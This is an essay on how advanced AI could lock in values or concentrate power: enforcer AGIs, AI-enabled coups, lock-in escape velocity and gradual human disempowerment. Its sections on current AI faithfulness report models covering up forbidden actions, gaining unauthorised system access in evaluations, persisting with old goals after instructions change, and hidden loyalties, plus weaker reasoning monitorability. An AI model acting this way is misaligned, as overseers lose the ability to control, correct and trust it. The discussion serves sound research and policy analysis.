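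People might be a greater threat. In principle, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost perhaps $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people at that price would have cost some $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output, so the proposal depends on computing becoming much cheaper. The price has historically fallen by a factor of six to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, watching one person would cost around $2,400 a year after two decades.

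The institution may not need such thorough surveillance. It would mainly have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength, or leaving for space and returning as rivals. Its weak point might be computer security, because a hack that would do limited harm in a decentralised world could be disastrous if one institution ran everything.

### A constitution with its own enforcer

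MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a dominant institution could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The institution would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would either put this AGI in charge of the country or design all its military and police AI systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working systems learned and changed, reload the original to check that those systems were still loyal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify what the other's AI systems would obey.

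Rulers who did not die would also give an institution continuity. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of a person could come into conflict, since each would want its own happiness.

Mortal people could achieve something similar by designing their successors. Parents might choose their children's values, and companies already try to choose those of their AI systems. A dictator could create subjects who approved of the regime, but a generation's values could become fixed even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it would end once a generation passed on its values perfectly.

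People might also make their own values permanent, as the religious zealot in the previous section did. MacAskill thinks social pressure could make this common. Communities might expect their members to give themselves an unshakeable revulsion towards whatever views the community condemned, along with a wish to keep that revulsion.

These methods would preserve an institution's aims, but a rival or an unexpected event could still defeat it. Technological maturity, the point at which invention stops, would rule out surprises from new technology. Rivals would matter less under lasting defence-dominance, where territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. An institution could then last without any single power ruling the world. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them, so a permanent advantage would have to be one that still held when invention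 stopped. MacAskill thinks defenders might have such an advantage in space, where distance could make star systems so hard to conquer that their first owners kept them indefinitely. The first claims could come early, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

### How faithful AI systems are now

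The weakest step is keeping the AI systems faithful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious problem for an enforcer meant to work for a million years, because most of what it encountered would be unlike its training.

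Researchers at Anthropic had demonstrated the problem in May. They trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. It then did better on the test, but no better on separate automated audits. An institution that trusted the test would have overestimated its system's safety. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs worked better, and improved behaviour in situations very different from the training material. This is mildly encouraging for MacAskill's scheme, which also begins by teaching an AI to understand a constitution.

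There is also evidence that AI systems can help with the maintenance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. But each fault already had a public benchmark to show whether a fix worked, and none exists for whether an AI has slowly come to misread its founding document.

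Supervisors may also find it harder to follow the systems' reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Lindsey's team is working on methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

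Some failures have been more deliberate than drift. Lindsey mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company blamed poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they suggest that an enforcer could damage an institution by pursuing its assigned task too zealously.

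The assumption of independent failures also looks doubtful for AI judges. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. All but an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Newer models then took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and could see its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift and usually made it worse. Two other models seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments.

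If five judges had all read the same misleading record, their votes would not be independent. Restarting each judge from a clean copy would help, but a clean copy has no information about the case, so someone has to brief it. If a system that has drifted writes the brief, the error may survive the reset. This is a good reason to give different copies different summaries, as *AGI and Lock-in* recommends, though all the summaries might still draw on the same bad records.

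In another of the experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit after the change. An enforcer with this habit would seem stable until someone lawfully amended the constitution, and would then keep enforcing the old version.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two kinds of drift that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the material an agent is working with. In binding drift, the goal and the things it refers to are both present, but the agent loses the connection between them. An AI enforcing a constitution might lose the text altogether, or it might recite every clause correctly but apply the word "citizen" to the wrong people. Storing a copy of the text works well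 against the first failure but may not help with the second.

None of this proves that faithful AGI is impossible. The experiments used language models that companies built quickly and under competition, whereas the institution in the argument would have decades and no rivals. Good behaviour in current models would not prove that faithful AGI is possible either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The 2026 evidence does make this step look difficult, and it does not support the idea that copying and voting would be enough.

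### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, yet it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning didn't change.

*AGI and Lock-in* largely accepts the last point, which is why it relies on resets and supervision as well as on the design of individual systems. On software, it would probably reply that programs mostly stop working because the world around them changes. A program from 1985 may be intact but useless because no machine is left to run it. A dominant institution could preserve the machine too, and slow the changes around it. The drawback is stagnation, and Hanson's objection applies more strongly the more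 of the world the institution leaves free to change.

Hanson also argues that immortality would not produce a takeover, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. He thinks MacAskill's case depends on "foom", a scenario in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. The two Forethought works describe other routes, in which most of the world's powers could agree to create a dominant institution, or individual countries could entrench themselves at home behind strong defences. But MacAskill does expect very fast AI progress to turn a small lead into a decisive one, so he and Hanson disagree about how likely this is.

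Hanson's last objection is that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. *AGI and Lock-in* agrees that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable civilisation. But a limit that distant would not help people living under a bad regime.

### Feasible is not the same as likely

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems can be kept faithful. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could choose to stagnate completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that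 a society could be stable for a trillion years, and consider the case robust enough to justify a probability of at least 20%.

These estimates cover only whether people could build such an institution, regardless of whether anyone would want to. The three allow that perhaps almost no one would create an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also expect reaching agreement with other powers to be a larger obstacle than the expense, which might be minor for a society made rich by AI.

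On the other hand, leaders might want extreme stability for ordinary reasons. If AGI greatly sped up invention and war, a human leader could live through centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years. Staying in office until old age might then require institutions far more stable than any that exist now, and making those institutions last even longer might take little extra effort.

MacAskill is more willing to judge likelihood. He thinks it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and fairly likely that somebody will then try to exert it, perhaps by first taking power briefly and then extending their rule. As a rough guide to timing, he cites forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. But he says he is not confident that any of the events he describes will happen.

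He has plenty of historical evidence that people would try. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their faith had disappeared from Europe. But attempts are much more common than lasting successes. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

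## How concentrated power becomes permanent

Rulers can lose even enormous power, so anyone who thinks AI could concentrate power permanently has to explain how the holders would keep it as well as how they would get it. The definition in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) requires both. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire enough economic, political, military or ideological power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that disempowerment must become entrenched, creating a "self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

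The definition has three parts: acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. Acquisition is the easiest to observe. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These markets are very concentrated, but their customers are not disempowered, because they can still vote, sue and fund competitors. A dictator who has silenced most of a population meets the first two conditions, but the regime is not entrenched if a coup or an invasion could still end it.

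Rose Hadshar of Forethought uses a different test in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which counts power as extremely concentrated when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough, because no institution has that much power today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration would probably be hard to reverse, but does not make that part of the test. The world could therefore meet Hadshar's test and later recover, whereas Stead and Hobbs's definition excludes any order that people later overthrow.

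Concentrated power matters even before it becomes permanent, because it changes who decides what happens next. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that a dictator may well want to entrench their power, so having one raises the risk of entrenchment. He also expects people who seize power to be more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

### The people rulers have needed

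*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. It draws on *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2005 book by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. These supporters can also abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them, which fits Sandberg's observation that the people around dictators usually bring them down before old age does.

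Rulers also need many people outside their inner circle. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon takes large numbers of willing people, which limits how extreme a project can be. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A government can imprison workers, but it cannot confiscate their ability to work and use it without them, so even poor people have some bargaining power.

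A few battalions have occasionally seized a country by persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. In such cases, the size of the plot may matter less than whether anyone outside it would resist. Independent-minded officers are a safeguard even in years when none of them has to refuse an order, because a plotter cannot be sure what they would do.

Individual refusals have mattered in war as well. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded his submarine's captain, who wrongly believed that war had broken out, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI systems could allow for such disobedience. It predicts that commanders will replace human operators anyway,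 because the machines would be faster and perhaps cheaper, and a country that declined to use them might look irresponsible. It also suggests that each country insist on its *adversaries* keeping people in control of their weapons. This could save both sides if an adversary's officer disobeyed an order to attack.

### How AI could end that need

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could enable coups. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours discusses much of the same material. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group that controlled those systems could seize a government without anyone else's help. It would not have to persuade thousands of people to obey or stand aside.

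One way to get such control is through the chain of command. A head of state might insist that the government's AI systems answer to the leader personally instead of to the law. If the leader later cancelled an election, the systems would carry out the order. Many of the officials who would have objected might already have lost their jobs to those systems, and the systems might have no way to report wrongdoing. Control could also be hidden, as it would be if a company executive arranged for AI systems to have a secret loyalty that the governments buying them could not detect. Or an outsider might hack systems that had been loyal to someone else.

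Policing could require less labour well before anyone automates an army. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of maintaining large-scale surveillance. Several US police departments, in partnership with private companies, have already deployed systems that try to predict crime. A police force that needs no officers is still a long way off, since a person usually has to act on the predictions and can refuse to do so.

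History is somewhat reassuring, because democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and mature democracies almost never have coups. Militaries may also insist on safeguards before they deploy autonomous weapons, although rivalry with other countries could rush them. Plotters who did not trust their AI systems might hesitate, because the systems could turn on them. People who believe in the danger can reply that past plotters all needed human help, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on history. But nobody has ever attempted a coup with an AI workforce, so their argument has no direct evidence to support it.

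AI systems might also refuse to help. *Claude's constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. According to Doug Belshaw's blog *Open Thinkering*, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should resist helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

This safeguard has two gaps. First, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that wanted obedient models would presumably ask for specialised ones. Second, the rule lasts only if whoever trains the next model keeps it. Generals who dismiss a soldier with a conscience may find that the replacement has one too, but a developer could remove the rule from every copy of a model at once.

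But a ruler who replaces people with machines has new weaknesses. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear their armed forces, points out that AI strengthens the state but makes its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention several ways someone might take over an automated army, including political subversion, insiders and cyberattacks. A small group that used software to seize a country might therefore lose it to another small group using the same methods. AI-enabled coups could lead to a quick succession of unstable regimes, unless one of the winners found a way to prevent the next coup.

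### Sudden or gradual, deliberate or emergent

Hadshar separates how fast power becomes concentrated from why: it can happen quickly or slowly, and either because someone is seeking power or because of pressures that nobody directs. The four combinations look quite different, and the word "coup" suggests the sudden, planned one.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A head of state cancels an election and orders loyal military AI systems to enforce the decision. | An elected government spends ten years bringing the courts, the police and finally the army under its personal control. |
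| **Emergent** | Companies compete to release ever more persuasive AI systems, and within months most people can no longer work out what is in their own interests. | The companies with the best AI grow a little faster than everyone else each year, until governments cannot afford to oppose them. |

The slow power grab is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to assume that anything gradual is unplanned. Suppose a government saves money by buying AI systems to process benefit claims. Two years later, it changes the purchasing rules so that all such systems report to the president's office. It then uses them to replace retiring prosecutors and, after another election, retiring police officers. Every step has an innocent explanation and perhaps a majority in parliament, but the president has intended the result from the start. Slow entrenchment doesn't require AI. MacAskill includes Russia,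 Turkey and Belarus among the countries whose leaders have recently extended their power.

How a concentration of power can be detected and stopped depends partly on whether someone is planning it. A leader with a plan can pause when the public becomes alarmed and resume when it loses interest, so a quiet year may be weak evidence that the effort has ended. But plans leave orders, memos and accomplices that a journalist or a court might find. If power is shifting because companies are competing, there may be no conspiracy to uncover, and replacing one chief executive will not help if the successor faces the same competition.

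Hadshar expects real cases to be mixtures, and the 80,000 Hours article gives a fictional example. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates its own research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems, but the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035, the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to because their systems already draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

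The early steps in this story come from fear of a rival and an ordinary commercial lead. Later, the AI systems start to favour their maker in ways that weaker models cannot detect. Nobody could say which day the coup happened, and elections could continue throughout. In the interview, Hadshar imagined voters choosing whichever candidate offered the most generous state handouts, while a handful of people decided foreign policy and investment.

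This scenario requires several things to go wrong together. Wealth buys political influence, control over information makes that influence harder to see, and each captured institution brings more of both. According to the article, experts disagree about which of these matters most, and power might stay distributed for several reasons. AI may turn out less capable than expected, or automated research may speed up progress too little for any company to build a lasting lead. Voters, journalists and people who already hold power also have a strong interest in stopping newcomers, but they can act on it only if they can tell what is going on.

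### Why the usual ways of removing rulers might fail

Stead and Hobbs list several ways in which concentrated power could become entrenched. A leader might no longer need a ruling coalition, as described above. The population might also lose its bargaining power. If machines do all the economic and military work, people cannot gain leverage by striking and have little force with which to rebel, so they might be weaker than disenfranchised groups were in the past. (A government that no longer needs their taxes also has less reason to look after them, as the next section discusses.) Values built into AI systems could survive the leader's death, especially with the AGI enforcement described in the previous section. Society could also become too dependent on the systems to switch them off.

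The remaining mechanism is a lead that rivals cannot close. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate it with a toy model in which two economies follow the same growth curve, but one started a little earlier. In ordinary exponential growth, the leader would stay ahead by a constant ratio. In the model, the growth rate keeps rising, so the ratio increases. If the follower's economy has size e^(*t*²) at time *t* and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the leader's economy is larger by a factor of e^(2*t* + 1), which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2.

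A small lead could become overwhelming in this way, but that would not make it permanent. No economy can accelerate forever, and if both countries approach the same ceiling, the follower arrives a little later and the gap closes. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use its advantage before the gap closed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could, for example, secure scarce minerals, build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, or shape international rules to keep others out. Hadshar is not sure that the first country to reach space would gain a lasting advantage. If it didn't, a rival that survived the period of rapid growth could eventually catch up.

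### Lock-in escape velocity

Those in power don't need to solve all of these problems at the start. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in office for only ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure a further 40. MacAskill calls this use of short-lived control to secure ever longer control "lock-in escape velocity". The term is slightly misleading because, unlike a rocket that can switch off its engines once it reaches escape velocity, the leaders have to keep working to extend their control.

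A group that at first wants only to stay in office might later begin to fix particular laws or values. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that this could happen without anyone having a grand plan at the outset. It could also begin long before the technology for permanent control exists. The Forethought essay gives the example of the American Founding Fathers, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future even though they had no such technology.

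Leaders would have plenty of ordinary reasons to take each step. They can achieve more of their goals in office, and they may think it reckless to step down if they believe fascists or communists could take over. Some measures would also have a respectable purpose. Widespread surveillance, for instance, might help stop terrorists from making biological weapons, but it would be just as useful against the opposition.

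Political scientists already study how new regimes, democratic or authoritarian, gradually make themselves secure, which they call consolidation. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons why a group could extend the same process much further by buying its stability in stages:

- **Cost.** The group does not have to pay for everything at the start. It could pay for each extension with resources it had gained during the last one.
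- **Technology.** It does not need every tool at the start either. People could learn from experience how to build AI systems that stay loyal for longer.
- **Choice of values.** People who would hesitate to fix a set of values forever could begin by making society stable in other ways. As they reflected, perhaps for hundreds of years, they might grow more confident and become less and less likely to change course.

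The first two reasons make the process easier for almost any group. The third is more ambiguous, since people who are still making up their minds may decide to give up some control. If all of humanity took part, the result could resemble the long reflection that Ord has recommended, in which people make themselves safe and then think carefully about what to do with the universe. If only a small group held power, everyone else would depend on that group to reflect well.

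*AGI and Lock-in* also allows that stability might become harder to increase as it grows. A regime may deal with the easy threats first and be left with the hard ones. That would not rule out escape velocity, but it would weaken the idea that each extension of a regime's stability makes a longer one possible.

MacAskill wants to put the same process to good use. A leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, find that it needed more time and extend the pause. Or the world could hold a one-month constitutional convention, which might adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, objected that leaders who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, while the motives of people who are deliberating may change, so it is less clear why one short pause should lead to a longer one. Watts also noted that arrangements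 that bind the world for a month, then a year, then longer look rather like a gradual slide into lock-in.

Good intentions are not enough to distinguish a temporary concentration of power from a permanent one. A temporary constitution would be much safer if it lapsed unless people actively renewed it, and if those who wanted it to lapse still had the power to block renewal.

### How small the risks would have to be

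In MacAskill's example, the leaders will "very probably" survive each term, but over a long series of terms they could still fail. The calculation here is original and applies assumed risks to his schedule. The first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, so *n* terms last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. Three terms take 70 years, and seven take 1,270.

Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in every term, however long the term is. Its chance of surviving *n* terms is then 0.9ⁿ, which comes to about 50% after 1,000 years and 17% after a million. The longer terms make the regime much more likely to last. If every term lasted only ten years, its chance of reaching 1,000 years would be about one in 38,000. But the regime is still certain to fall eventually, because its chance of survival tends to zero.

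Now suppose the leaders also become better at keeping power, so that the risk halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chance of survival levels off near 81%. The table compares these two cases with two others and spreads the risk smoothly over each term.

| Chance of losing power in each term | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 trillion years | Survives forever |
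|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 50% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 1% every time | 94% | 85% | 69% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the term) | 77% | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Longer terms are therefore not enough for permanence, and neither is a falling risk if it falls too slowly, as the third row shows. For permanence to be possible, the risks of all the regime's terms must add up to a finite sum. When the risk halves each time, the sum is 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, which never exceeds 20%, so the chance of ever losing power cannot exceed 20% either. In the other three rows the sum grows without limit. The chance of surviving a term with risk *p* is at most e raised to the power −*p*, so the chance of surviving all the terms so far is at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks, which approaches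 zero as the sum grows.

The eventual fall of such a regime would be little comfort to the people living under it. Because each term is twice as long as the last, only about 37 terms fit into a trillion years, and a regime with a steady 1% risk of losing power per term would probably last that long. If lock-in is defined as lasting forever, the risks across all terms must have a finite sum, but if the definition requires only millions of years, a low enough risk in each term is enough.

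Halving the risk each time would be hard, though. Since the terms are getting longer, the risk per year has to fall to about a quarter of its previous level with every new term. It starts at roughly 1% a year, so by the eighth term, which begins after 1,270 years, it would have to be about one in 1.6 million a year. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters works out at about one in a million per year, so by then the regime would need to be better protected against asteroids and volcanoes than humanity is now, as well as safe from every human enemy.

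A single cause of failure that did not shrink would be enough to keep a regime from becoming permanent. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the ruler has a change of heart, or that a fault spreads through all the loyal AI systems at once. The regime would then probably fall within 10,000 years, however well it handled its other problems. Defenders of escape velocity therefore have to show that those in power could keep reducing every serious risk, including those from themselves and their AI systems.

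If they could, the danger would come early. In the halving example, more than three quarters of the regime's total chance of ever losing power falls within its first 30 years. Its chance of lasting forever rises from 81% on the first day to 90% if it survives ten years and 95% if it survives 30, and no single date separates a temporary government from a permanent one. Its opponents would have their best opportunities in those first decades, when its leaders could still truthfully say they had not made anything permanent.

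## How people could lose influence as AI replaces their work

A regime that extends its rule a few decades at a time has leaders who want to stay in power. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose their influence even if nobody wanted that to happen. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, and human influence over the economy, culture and the state would shrink as a side effect. The argument consists of six claims:

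1. Large social systems such as governments and markets now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
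4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause or worsen losses in the others.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The first claim is debatable. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. Kulveit and colleagues do not say that existing systems are just, and their argument depends only on people still having a good deal of influence to lose. But if ordinary people already struggle to correct their governments, they would start with fewer means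 of stopping that loss.

### Explicit and implicit influence

People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, buying, protesting or suing. Implicit influence comes from being needed, and people can have it without knowing. A hospital that needs nurses has to pay enough to attract them and cannot work them to exhaustion. A ministry that wants to cut off a town's benefits needs clerks to do it, and some of them will object, delay or call a newspaper. The previous section described how the need for willing helpers restrains people who plan coups, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to the everyday running of society. They suggest that people underrate implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it.

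Much of the explicit influence people have through voting and buying depends on their implicit influence, which comes from others needing their work. Most people shop with money they earned because an employer needed their work. One reason governments respect election results is that they could lose tax revenue, staff and soldiers if they didn't. AI could therefore weaken people's influence as voters and buyers even if every law protecting it stayed the same.

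### The economy

Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. These figures overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending. Employers have to pay people to get anything made, and people influence what gets made next by spending much of that pay. If AI could do every job, employers would no longer need to pay people for work, and those who live on wages would lose most of their influence over what gets made.

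In Restrepo's (2025) model of the long-run effects of AGI, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Once computers can do all the essential work, output depends on the sum of what people and computers produce, and only the computing keeps growing. Suppose people's work is worth 60 and computers' work 40. If computing grows a hundredfold while people produce as much as before, computers' work is worth 4,000 and labour's share drops from 60% to 1.5%. Wages don't have to fall, because in the model they end up equal to the value of the computing that could replace the worker, which might be more or less than people earn now.

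This example illustrates relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may live well. They could afford better food and medicine than anyone can today while most economic activity took place between AI-run companies, with little human involvement. Absolute disempowerment would mean people could no longer meet their basic needs. For example, AI-run companies might bid so much for land and energy that people could not afford to grow food or heat their homes.

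In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing as it stands. He points out that people own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. A few people would become extremely rich and most would lose their economic power, but humanity as a whole would keep its economic power.

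Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights hold only as long as a state enforces them, and people can nominally receive income without controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but monarchs, who once had a great deal of say in how it was spent, now have almost none. Davidson asked why this should worry anyone more than it does today, since the state already enforces all property rights. Another commenter, defending Kulveit's view, replied that someone who is robbed of their savings but can still work will not starve, but a pensioner robbed of their pension might. That seems right, because the ability to work is hard to confiscate and keeps producing income, whereas a government can take a share portfolio once and for all. But Davidson is also right that losing wages is different from losing everything,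 and the paper has no detailed account of how AI would come to own most capital.

### Culture

Until now people have had to make, choose and pass on every idea, song and custom, which has limited how harmful a culture could become. If a creed persuaded its followers to stop farming, they would starve, and their neighbours would see the result. Davidson considers this one of the paper's best points because an automated economy would remove that limit. The followers would still eat, and AI systems could keep spreading the creed whether or not it benefited its followers.

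Under relative disempowerment, people would still have films and friendships they liked, but AI systems would produce most new ideas and argue about them among themselves, too quickly for people to follow. Under absolute disempowerment, culture would begin to work against human interests. For example, people might come to believe that humanity ought to make way for AI.

Davidson expects consumers to prevent this because AI systems will make what people want if people have most of the money. He also expects people who fall for addictive or manipulative material to do visibly badly, so others will copy those who chose better. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. He gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have hardly any money but still influence American political debate and what Elon Musk thinks.

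Another commenter was more hopeful, pointing out that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because no royalist was nearly as witty. AI could make wit easy to produce. Even if groups on the side of humanity funded only 1% of the AI systems that produced culture, their work might be nearly as engaging as that of the other 99%, and people who found it more appealing could choose it. This assumes that people can find such work and still recognise what is good for them.

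*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture is affected first, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It also argues that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but its source for this is from 2014, too early to establish what social media did over the following decade.

The change might also begin in workplace teams that combine people and AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If the AI makes a team's work reflect its human members' values less, but the team is still faster than people alone, the market will still reward the team. An editor who disliked the result could refuse to use an assistant, but would then lose commissions to editors who used one.

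### The state

States need people to pay taxes, fight and staff the government, which gives rulers a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. AI could supply the revenue, weapons and administration instead. Under relative disempowerment, people might still vote and use good public services, but AI would draft, interpret and apply laws too complicated for any citizen or legislator to understand. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat people as an expense or a security risk and might stop protecting them.

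Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue. Producing oil takes few workers, so a government can become rich without a productive population. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison into a theory in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that AGI will remove powerful people's incentive to invest in everyone else, much as oil has done for some governments, and that today's power structures could then become permanent, ending social mobility. In their theory some people keep power, so it is closer to the concentration of power described in the previous section than to all of humanity losing influence.

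The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on jobs and subsidies for citizens while giving them little say in politics, which is closer to relative disempowerment than what has happened in Venezuela. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly groups the two with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it has remained one. These cases support the view that governments may neglect people they do not need, but they also suggest that institutions built beforehand can prevent this. Even oil states have needed human soldiers and officials, so the cases do not show whether such institutions would be enough if a state needed neither.

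Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state. He doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs unless AI were misaligned. There may be only a few dozen such people, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to agree among themselves before it was too late. Kulveit replies that the people nominally in charge of a state or large company often serve the institution more than they control it. If the US government's AI systems are loyal to the institution, people may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

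Kulveit mentioned the British monarchy as a case in which formal power stopped meaning real power. A commenter pointed out that the process was hardly quiet: Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who did not. The example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing the power that came with them, but it is poor evidence that they lose power without noticing.

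### How losses spread, and how remedies can shift the burden

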